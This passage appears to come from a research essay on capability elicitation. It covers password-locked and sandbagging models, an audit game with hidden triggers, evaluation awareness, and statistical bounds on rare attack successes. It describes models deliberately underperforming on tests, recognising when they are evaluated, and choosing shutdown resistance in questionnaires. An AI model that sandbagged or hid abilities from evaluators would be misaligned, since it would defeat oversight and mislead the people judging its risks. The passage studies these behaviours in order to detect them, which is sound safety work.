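D measures how far the passage by itself pulls the layer's output away from the target, and γ limits how much each prompt token can counteract that pull. Both can be calculated from the weights and the passage, given a limit on the size of the numbers that represent each token. Meeting the condition proves that no such prompt exists for one layer, but a complete model stacks dozens of layers with other operations in between. The condition also becomes harder to meet as k grows, so it cannot rule out sufficiently long prompts.

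The high percentages don't show that a short prompt could also bring out a competent plan. The search programs knew the target token and could measure how close each prompt came to producing it. Someone who needs a model to write a plan usually doesn't know what a good one looks like, so they can't measure prompts this way.

The number of short prompts also limits how many long outputs they can produce. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible prompts of ten tokens and about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Without random sampling, each prompt leads to one output, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of those texts. This count doesn't show which texts are out of reach. Many different texts could describe a competent plan, and ten-token prompts may be able to produce some of them.

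Bhargava and colleagues also searched for a new prompt for each passage and target, while an agent needs one prompt that keeps working as its observations change. They left longer outputs, step-by-step reasoning and tool use to future work. Their main search method for prompts of four or more tokens uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted model would have to search in some other way.

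### A claim that testing can support

No test could refute the unrestricted claim that some prompt might turn the model into a capable optimizing agent, so a sceptic is right to call it empty. A claim can be tested if it specifies who is searching, what access they have, how much time and money they spend, and when the search ends. One such claim is that nobody in group A, working within those limits, will find a scaffold for which R(M, s) is at least r before date T. A single documented success within the limits would refute this claim, and failed attempts can count in its favour.

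How much they count depends on how good the testers are. Let q be the probability, before any testing, that the people in question could find a working scaffold. Let d be the probability that the testers would find one if those people could. If the testers fail, the probability falls to

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a prompt exists. If a test had a 90% chance of finding an existing one, a test that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If the test had only a 10% chance, the probability stays at about 47%. When the claim covers all possible prompts, the chance of finding one is almost zero because no search can try nearly all of them, so even a very long series of tests that find nothing barely changes the probability.

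*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how a developer might make d high. The developer can't ask the real attackers to take the test, so it uses a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as they are. If this team can't get the model to do the harmful task, the real attackers probably can't either.

In the post's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers these terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. It cannot match everybody who works on openly published AI software, but both the team and the terrorists can use whatever those people publish. The test can therefore be judged by comparing the team's labour and skills with the terrorists'.

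That comparison is incomplete, because the best strategy for a model may not be one that people would think of. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. A large team could therefore share a blind spot that an outsider lacks. The team could also fail because the model is sandbagging, a separate problem that more labour may not solve.

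### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model and claims that amateur criminals could not use it to take over a company's computer network. Redwood Research divides the assessment of such a claim into four steps: define the risk, build a similar task that is safe to test, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate from the result to the real risk. All the numbers in this example are invented except the 100 contractors.

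| Part of the claim | Value |
|---|---|
| Test task | A simulated network attack with 32 steps |
| Success | One complete run |
| Attackers | 40 groups of three people |
| Access | Programming interface, without weights or fine-tuning |
| Effort | 200 hours per person |
| Money | $5,000 per group for model calls, at $20 per run |
| Period | Six months after release |

The definition of success has to allow for attackers who discard their failures. Each group can make 250 runs. If a complete attack worked in only 2% of independent runs, a group would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98²⁵⁰). A developer that counted an attack as successful only if it worked in, say, half of all runs would overlook this one.

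Together, the attackers have 24,000 hours of work and $200,000, enough for 10,000 runs. The developer hires 100 contractors for eight weeks of 40 hours, or 32,000 hours in total, and gives them $300,000 for 15,000 runs. The contractors start in separate teams so that they try different ideas, then pool their results halfway through. They also get every published scaffold that might help and a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which gives them advantages that the attackers lack. The developer still has to check that the contractors know as much about breaking into networks as the attackers do, because extra hours do not make up for missing expertise.

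If the team completes the attack, the developer's argument fails, but its claim might still be true because attackers, unlike the team, would face a model that refuses. The developer can then try the same method on the version it plans to release. If the method also works there, within one group's budget, that would be very strong evidence against the claim.

If no run completes the task, the developer should look at how far the runs got. If the best run reached step 12 in the second week and no run got further in the remaining six, that is fairly good evidence that more work of the same kind would not have helped. If later runs instead reached step 21 in the fifth week and step 29 in the eighth, the team was still improving when its time ran out. The developer should not make the claim in that case, because an attacker with one better idea might complete the task.

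In the first case, suppose the developer initially gave a 20% chance that any of the groups could succeed, and thinks the team had a 90% probability, d, of finding a working method if any group could. After the team finds none, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If d is only 50%, it falls to about 11%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on d, which the developer can't learn from this test alone. Estimating it requires separate experiments in which somebody hides a known ability in a model and testers try to find it. How low the success rate must be after 15,000 failed runs is a separate statistical question.

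The developer still has to extrapolate from the simulation to real networks. A real company may have staff who notice repeated failed attacks, which would help the developer's case, or weaker security than the simulation, which would hurt it.

The finished claim is only that the probability is small that any of these 40 groups will succeed through the interface within six months. It does not mean that no prompt would work. It also does not cover a well-funded group like the one Anthropic caught using Claude Code for espionage. Assessing such a group would require a stronger team and a separate test.

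### When outside methods improve

The contractors can only use methods that exist during the test, while the attackers can also use whatever other people discover in the following six months. Redwood Research acknowledges that scaffolds and post-training might improve radically after a test, and that a developer probably can't assemble a team that matches the entire machine-learning research community. For example, a team that tested a model in 2021 could have been far more skilled than any attacker and still have missed chain-of-thought prompting.

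Redwood Research proposes two remedies. A developer can forecast how much outside methods will improve and allow for that in advance, or it can repeat the test as conditions change. In the example, the developer might retest every two months, and immediately if someone publishes a much better scaffold. It should also retest if prices fall. If the cost of a run dropped from $20 to $5, each group could afford 1,000 runs instead of 250, and the attackers' combined total would rise past the contractors' 15,000 to 40,000.

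Repeating the test protects people only if the developer can act on a bad result, and it can't once people have downloaded the weights. The developer then has to rely on the forecast it made at release, which must account for any new methods people might invent for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

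## Do the methods of elicitation find abilities known to be hidden?

The strength of a failed search as evidence that a model lacks an ability depends on d, the probability that the search would have found the ability if it were there. Researchers can estimate d by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and testing whether a method brings it out. Because they know the ability is there, they can attribute any failure to the method.

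### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. A tester who doesn't know the password therefore sees only a weak model. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. To stop the model from responding to just any extra sentence, they put a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", into 80% of the training examples with weak answers.

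They define a model as having an ability if some prompt brings it out without supplying it, and they call the ability hidden from a tester who doesn't know any such prompt.

The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. They mainly used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, many written by GPT-4. Three of the four main tasks required a written answer, and the fourth was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

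| Task | Problems | Locked model | Demonstrations that recovered most of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | often one |
| Explaining a fault in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | a large gap remained |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | a few hundred |

On the tasks with written answers, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU may have needed more demonstrations because its answers are single letters. With four options, a letter carries at most two bits of information, while a page of working shows the model in detail what kind of answer to give.

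Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored ability in the others, and this usually worked even when each branch had its own password. A tester may therefore not need examples of the exact task, at least when the lock covers a broad area.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered much more than their number. When Llama-7B, a weaker model, wrote them, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below its own level with the password, however many examples it got. For fault explanations, a large gap remained even when the demonstrations were the reference answers. The strong model had learned to explain faults through a form of reinforcement learning, which had improved it more than imitating the reference answers could. Demonstrations from the strong model nearly closed the gap, but a real tester would not have that model.

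These experiments are a poor test of whether prompting can uncover hidden abilities, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts. A jailbreak that unlocked one of these models would be little evidence that prompting works on models that are harder to unlock.

### When nobody can demonstrate the task

Some abilities may exceed what any person can demonstrate, but testers can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a good answer. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times.

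This recovered most of the ability in coding and fault explanation, but not in mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that almost none of its answers were worth rewarding. Fifty rounds produce 32,000 answers. If the locked model is right once in a million attempts, the repeated-attempts formula gives only about a 3% chance that any of those answers is right, and without a right answer the training has nothing to reinforce. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations beforehand helped a great deal, because the model then produced some right answers that training could reinforce.

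So d appears to be high when testers can fine-tune the model on good demonstrations, and lower when they can only grade its answers to a task it almost always fails.

Hofstätter and colleagues used the same design in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides password-locked models, they built "circuit-broken" ones, in which training disrupts the model's internal processing unless the password is present. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a few samples was effective at recovering locked abilities in Hofstätter's study, and that anti-refusal training was also effective in some cases. Anti-refusal training teaches a model to comply with harmful requests but does not teach the hidden skill.

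### An audit by people who did not know the answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, removed that advantage by splitting into two teams of three or four people. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which ones did.

Both sandbagging models were made from Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on many tasks unless the prompt began with a string of unused symbols. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and only when the description of its tools was indented with the usual four spaces. With two spaces, it performed normally. The red team also gave two of the harmless models odd behaviors to make them look suspicious.

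The blue team first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It then had 80 more hours, when it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
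| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it declared Cedar the only model fit for release. The errors are clear, though the percentages are probably exaggerated because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one.

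Prompting misled the team most. The team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Some irrelevant prompts improved the harmless models as much as sensible ones did, and Cedar gained less from prompting than two harmless models. Reading Cedar's answers didn't help either, because its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a small model.

Deception probes trained on the models' activations pointed to Cedar. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to override its other evidence.

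Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration worked far better, restoring Cedar's full performance on every task where the team tried it. The team ran out of time before trying it on the hacking puzzles, and so missed Oak's hidden ability. The researchers later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points.

That success depended on choosing the right task. A demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but demonstrations of other tasks did not raise Oak's. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' result that demonstrations carry over between subjects, probably because their models were locked on every subject, while Oak was locked only on hacking. A demonstration in any subject could therefore help unlock their models. Anti-refusal training failed on both Cedar and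 Oak. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it worked in earlier studies because the training examples were closer to the test.

Adding random noise to a model's weights was also disappointing. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had reported that this often raises the scores of sandbagging models but only lowers those of ordinary models. Taylor and colleagues saw scores roughly double in models prompted to underperform. But on tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged, the best score with noise averaged only 9% above the normal score, compared with 4% where models were not sandbagging. Methods that work on models prompted to underperform may therefore do little on models trained to do so.

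One demonstration per task recovered the ability in both sandbagging models, which suggests a high d, but two cases are too few to estimate it precisely. If the method worked only 22% of the time, it would still succeed in both cases about once in 20 experiments. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, which they may not be, because the two models shared a parent.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching it?

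Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by more than hiding had lowered it. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the lock can't account for the whole gain. Baobab, which had no hidden ability, gained 10 points on the science questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

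One way to separate the two effects is to measure how much information a model has to take from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this amount as

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i, in bits, just before it trains on that example. L is the final model's average error on new examples. The difference is what the model had to learn during training.

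Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Its error starts at two bits per answer, which is the level of guessing, and ends at 0.2. If the model already had the ability, the error might fall to 0.2 after five examples, and the total error above that level would be about 9 bits (5 × 1.8). If it had to learn the subject, the error might fall steadily over all 1,000 examples, and the total would be about 900 bits. The starting and final errors are the same in both cases, so the difference shows only in how the error falls during training.

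*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models and found that drawing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, often a few bits from one example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few weights could hardly store a new skill, which means most of the skill must have been in the model beforehand.

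The tic-tac-toe result shows a limit of this reasoning. A winning sequence of moves is also only a few bits long, and a model can learn it from one example without knowing how to play. If a model passes a test after receiving only a little information, that is good evidence it already had the ability only if the test varies enough that no short recipe would pass it.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned the idea into an auditing method. They gave each of five small models a bad habit, such as leaving out safety warnings, that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. They tried ten ways of bringing the habits out by prompting. Five were forms of prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it, and the other five asked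 the model to play a different character. None of the ten methods distinguished the models with a hidden habit from controls without one.

Kane and colleagues next fine-tuned all the models on blatant examples of each habit, changing only a small share of the weights. Models that already had the habit learned from the examples faster. The difference was usually clear when they changed 3 to 10% of the weights. No model learned anything when they changed too few, and every model learned the habit when they changed them all.

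### Do undiscovered abilities resemble locked ones?

Early base models acquired chain-of-thought reasoning through the way they learned from text. Nobody had deliberately locked it, but people still took some time to find the words that brought it out. The experiments are useful for judging what released models can do only if the same methods also work on abilities that nobody locked.

There are good reasons to think locked abilities are easier to recover than abilities no developer has ever exercised. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on strong answers to the same task the models were meant to do badly, with a simple rule for when to give those answers. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning changes abilities from pre-training only minimally, and that further training can revive one that seems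 lost. Training on a few of the weak model's own bad answers was enough to loosen some of Greenblatt and colleagues' locks.

In the main experiments, the researchers added the lock after pre-training. To test whether this made the results too optimistic, they trained very small networks to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned the task first and the lock later, while others learned both together from the start. The second group took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but all of them eventually unlocked. This is somewhat reassuring, though the networks had 18 million weights, thousands of times fewer than current models.

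Kane and colleagues provide some evidence from a model whose behaviours nobody had deliberately hidden. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers fine-tuned 5% of a small set of added weights, the model reached 64% of its fully trained level for the false claims and 0% for the other two behaviours. The method agreed with the search without using any of its prompts. But any such model can write an angry reply, so the experiment measured the model's readiness to do something rather than its ability to do it.

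In another respect, a merely undiscovered ability should be easier to find, because the model hasn't been trained to hide it. One sentence was enough to elicit chain-of-thought reasoning, while 16 prompts chosen by experts failed on Cedar.

An ability that requires a new combination of skills is much harder to judge. A model might be able to write code, check results and revise a plan, yet never have combined these skills over a week of work. No password would unlock that combination, because the model has never performed it. The tester may have no demonstrations to train the model on, and reinforcement learning would rarely come across a success. A high d on school mathematics or multiple-choice questions therefore gives little reason to expect a high d here. Competent long-term agency is closer to this case than to a locked skill.

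### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

In these experiments people hid the abilities, but a model might also underperform on its own, which would be more troubling. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, cite earlier work in which models deliberately did badly on tests without being explicitly told to, though in settings that researchers had designed to make this likely. Taylor and colleagues think today's models would probably not escape detection reliably without special training, but they don't claim to be sure.

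A score well below chance can reveal sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that psychologists use on people who may be faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses should get about 25 right, and has about a one in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. However, when the small models in the study were told to underperform, they favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding right answers. A model that always picks the first option scores about 25%, the same as one that guesses. The test would also miss Cedar, which scored like a weak but honest model.

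Niyigaba and colleagues instead looked inside four models. They measured how closely the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, varied together when the models answered honestly and when a prompt gave them a reason to fail. Heads in the same group became less connected during sandbagging under all four methods of defining the groups. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the suppressed ability than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. Switching off these targeted heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. But the method needs a recording of honest answers, and a tester who suspects a model of sandbagging doesn't know which answers are honest.

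To sandbag only on tests, a model needs some way to recognise them. Oak's indentation cue was an artificial example. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) confirms that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, although measurements of how often are unreliable. The choice of model used to write the sample conversations accounted for about 11% of the variation in the results and could change the ranking of the models tested. Prompts that revealed this awareness well in one model could do no better than chance in another.

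It is also uncertain how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them. In one experiment, this changed how often models acted covertly. In another, on downloadable reasoning models, it had at most a small effect on their answers. Some outside evaluators already take the problem seriously. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

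Most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than how well they perform. A model that recognises a test and tries its best anyway still gets a valid score. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a low score, but it is not evidence that the model's true ability is higher.

Fine-tuning is the best available answer to that doubt, but it has weaknesses. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could perform well wherever it recognises training and continue to sandbag elsewhere. During reinforcement learning, the model could also fail so consistently that there is never a good answer to reward. Nobody trained Cedar or Oak to do either, so the ease of recovering their abilities doesn't show that it would be as easy with a model that did.

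### What evaluators can reach and users cannot

Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence than prompting because the tester does not have to guess the right words. Each demonstration shows which weights to change and in what direction, whereas a failed prompt gives little indication of what to try next. The right string of symbols would have restored Cedar's ability immediately, but someone who could only write prompts had almost no way of finding that string.

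An evaluator who fine-tunes a model may therefore reach abilities that a customer of a chat product cannot. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, and METR (2025) reviewed the method. This test matched the threat, since anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model. If outsiders can only prompt a model, success after fine-tuning shows that training can reach the ability, but not whether any prompt that people could find would bring it out.

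A failure after thorough fine-tuning is better evidence of what those users can do. If good demonstrations and direct changes to the weights don't produce a skill, a differently worded request is unlikely to. But this doesn't extend to everything a user can build because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, fine-tuning does not measure what tools and scaffolds add. For example, the first ARC-AGI-3 scaffold would have discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move even if the model had been fine-tuned.

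## Can the chance of a success never seen in testing be estimated?

When every run in a test fails, the measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may only be low. Suppose each of n independent runs succeeds with probability p, so that all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often quote a 95% upper limit, which is the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

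p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 failures leave room for a success rate of 1%, and at that rate a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes.

In the earlier example, 100 contractors made 15,000 failed runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.02%. The attackers could afford 10,000 runs. If the true rate were at the limit, they would average two successes and have an 86% chance of at least one. To bring that chance below 5%, the contractors would have needed about 600,000 failures, at a cost of $12 million. The true rate could also be zero, and counting failures can't show which is true.

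The limit applies only to the mix of prompts and scaffolds that the testers sampled. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 works every time and the rest never work. A test of 300 random prompts has a 74% chance of including none that work. The 1% limit still holds, because a random prompt works only 0.1% of the time. But once somebody finds a working prompt and posts it online, other users can copy it and succeed every time.

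The limit also applies only to the run-time budget the testers used. According to METR (2026), a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes only if the agent's results reliably level off at a fairly low budget.

### Milestones and expert help

Testers who can't do more runs can try to learn more from each one. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to do this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

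The milestone method divides a task into steps and multiplies the success rates:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × …

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* gives the example of a task with two steps, each of which the agent completes one time in 20. The agent therefore completes the whole task one time in 400, so 100 runs of the whole task will probably all fail. About 95 of them stop at the first step and provide no data on the second. With milestones, the tester runs the first step 100 times, then runs the second step 100 times with the first already done. This takes about the same total computation, but the variance of the estimate is 9.5 times lower.

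Milestones can also lower the upper limit when no run succeeds. If five of 100 attempts pass the first step and all 100 attempts at the second fail, the limit for the second step is 3%, and the limit for the whole task is about 0.15% (5% × 3%). The real limit is somewhat higher, because this calculation treats the 5% as exact. If 100 runs of the whole task all failed, the limit would be 3%.

If the agent never gets past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues fall back on "expert best-of-N". At each point where the agent would act, the model produces N possible actions, and the tester ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Picking the action ranked i multiplies the estimated chance of success by

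1 / (i(i + 1)).

Suppose a task takes three actions, and the expert picks the first option, then the third, then the second. The estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%. The idea is that a model that needs little help is close to succeeding alone. But the formula is somewhat arbitrary. Its value falls as the rank i rises, and the values for all possible ranks add up to 1, but it isn't based on how often the model would choose the right action.

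Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They used ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so 100 full runs per task were enough to measure the actual success rate. They then had the model attempt each milestone 100 times, and ran each task three times with an expert choosing among 16 options. The table shows five of the tasks.

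| Task | Actual rate | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a small program, run it, modify it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Follow puzzles from one file to the next | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Submit 1, then keep doubling it | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

Both methods gave estimates below the actual rate on all ten tasks. For milestones, the actual rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on seven tasks. When Højmark and colleagues counted a complete run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the rate fell outside the interval on one. Multiplying the milestone probabilities is therefore sound, but it leaves out runs that succeed without passing every milestone in order. In one task, the researchers expected the model to work in kilometres per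 hour, but it used marathons per hour. In another, a model that had failed the earlier steps had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing a later answer.

The program-editing task is the most relevant because it had the lowest success rate, and its milestone estimate was 30 times too low. Some of that gap may be noise, since only three of 100 runs succeeded, but the post also identifies a likely cause. Only seven attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and attempts at the second milestone had to start from those. When the researchers started them from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%, well above the 1% of complete runs that passed every milestone. So the estimate also depends on where the tester starts each step.

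The expert method did much worse, and its estimates had little relation to the actual rates. At each step, the formula halves the estimated chance of success even when the first option is right and nearly all the others would also work. The doubling task has eight easy steps, and eight halvings give 1/256, or 0.4%, which matches the method's estimate, although the model almost always completed the task. A conversion table could not fix this, because adding a trivial last step, such as printing "hello world", halves the estimate while barely changing the actual rate.

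For a safety test, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The post advises against using either method for critical decisions and recommends relying only on complete runs. That advice may be too strict for tasks that can be done in almost only one way, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, in that order. But open-ended tasks can be done in many more ways, and a capable agent can find more of them. The models in this test are old, but newer models would not remove these errors, because they come from how the methods work.

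### From a thousand requests to a hundred thousand

Testers learn more from a failed prompt if they can measure how close it came to working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted output, then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

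Suppose the strongest prompt in 100 works once in 100 million tries, and the strongest in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has halved from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the strongest prompt in 10,000 will work once in 100 tries, and the strongest in 100,000 will work once in ten. A developer that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no successes.

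In general, if p is the probability of success for the strongest prompt in n, the model assumes that for large n

−log(−log p) = c·log n + d.

Jones and colleagues estimate c and d by fitting a straight line to the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three distributions. The researchers chose the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training.

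They first tested the method on requests for dangerous information that models are supposed to refuse. For each of 19 topics, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. They used the target model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to answer each prompt with one particular harmful sentence, which avoids sampling millions of answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

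These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were that close 86% of the time. But the average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. For a safety test, that difference may matter more than the average error.

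Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic version in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote full answers. In some cases, no test prompt worked more than half the time but a later one did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

Another experiment is closer to how outsiders adapt a released model. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of choosing that option under any system prompt, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no test prompt had raised the probability above 50%. They acknowledge that choosing an option in a questionnaire is very different from acting on it.

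The method can also estimate the chance that at least one of many prompts succeeds when each is tried once, but with 1,000 test prompts these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All of these experiments concern single answers, and agents are much harder to measure. No single sentence's probability represents the chance of a completed network attack, so testers would have to run each prompt many times. At the $10 per run that AISI paid on its hacking puzzles, 100 runs of each of 1,000 prompts would cost $1 million. If the true success rates were around one in a million, nearly all the results would still be zero, and testers could not fit a line to them. Milestones could measure partial progress, but they would bring back the problem of unexpected routes.

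The forecasts also assume that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who see a refusal will change their approach, but the experiments included no such attackers. The experiments also went no further than 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular model receives billions of requests.

### Forecasting the next models

Another way to estimate a success rate that nobody has observed is to extrapolate from earlier models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) do this for agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Their forecast has two stages:

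1. A straight line relates a model's release date to its Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two chatbots' answers.
2. An S-shaped curve relates the Elo rating to the success rate on a benchmark.

The curve allows for slow progress at first, faster progress in the middle and levelling off near 100%. In tests on data from 38 earlier models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions based on the date alone. But some of these tests involved predicting only about two months ahead.

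The researchers also had to decide how well someone would use each model. With their own simple scaffold, which provided a command line, Python and a file editor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The leading public scaffolds often used more computation and had knowledge of the benchmark built in, so the 29-point gap doesn't measure software quality alone. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a forecast for each level of elicitation.

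| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is the expert level) | 0.73 | no forecast |

They also predicted that the SWE-bench score would reach 90% around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and around January 2028 with the simple one. They expected agents to reach the expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is almost too wide to be useful.

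The simple-scaffold forecast of 54% for SWE-bench was too low. LayerLens, a company that sells evaluations, reports in its blog post *The test your agent never took* that Qwen3.7 Max scored 70.6% and 72.8% in two runs with mini-SWE-agent, which is at least as simple as the researchers' scaffold. Some of the difference may be due to the date, since the forecast would be higher for a model released later in 2026.

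Liu and Han's experiment provides stronger evidence. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest problems in the benchmark. It would reach 90% on all 500 if it failed no more than 42 of the other 455, or about 9%. That is plausible, since it failed only 18% of the hardest ones. If so, a simple scaffold would have reached 90% by autumn 2026, more than a year ahead of the forecast. However, the problems and their solutions are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

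Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they fitted them mostly to models from before the reasoning systems, which can use much more computation on a problem without help from a scaffold. The forecasts also implied a 33-point difference between the simple scaffold and the best ones in January 2026. But Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. This suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29-point gap was a poor guide to later models, although Claude Code is a general product rather than a scaffold built for this benchmark.

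Even a perfect forecast of such a score would not give the chance that a user who keeps trying succeeds. LayerLens found that, across the two Qwen runs, the model solved 53 of the 500 problems in one run but not the other. It solved 66.4% of the problems in both runs and 77% in at least one.

### When somebody invents a new scaffold

These methods all assume that later attempts will resemble the ones the data came from. A new scaffold can break that assumption even if the model stays the same. Højmark and colleagues point out that on long tasks, even a slightly lower error rate can make an agent much more likely to succeed.

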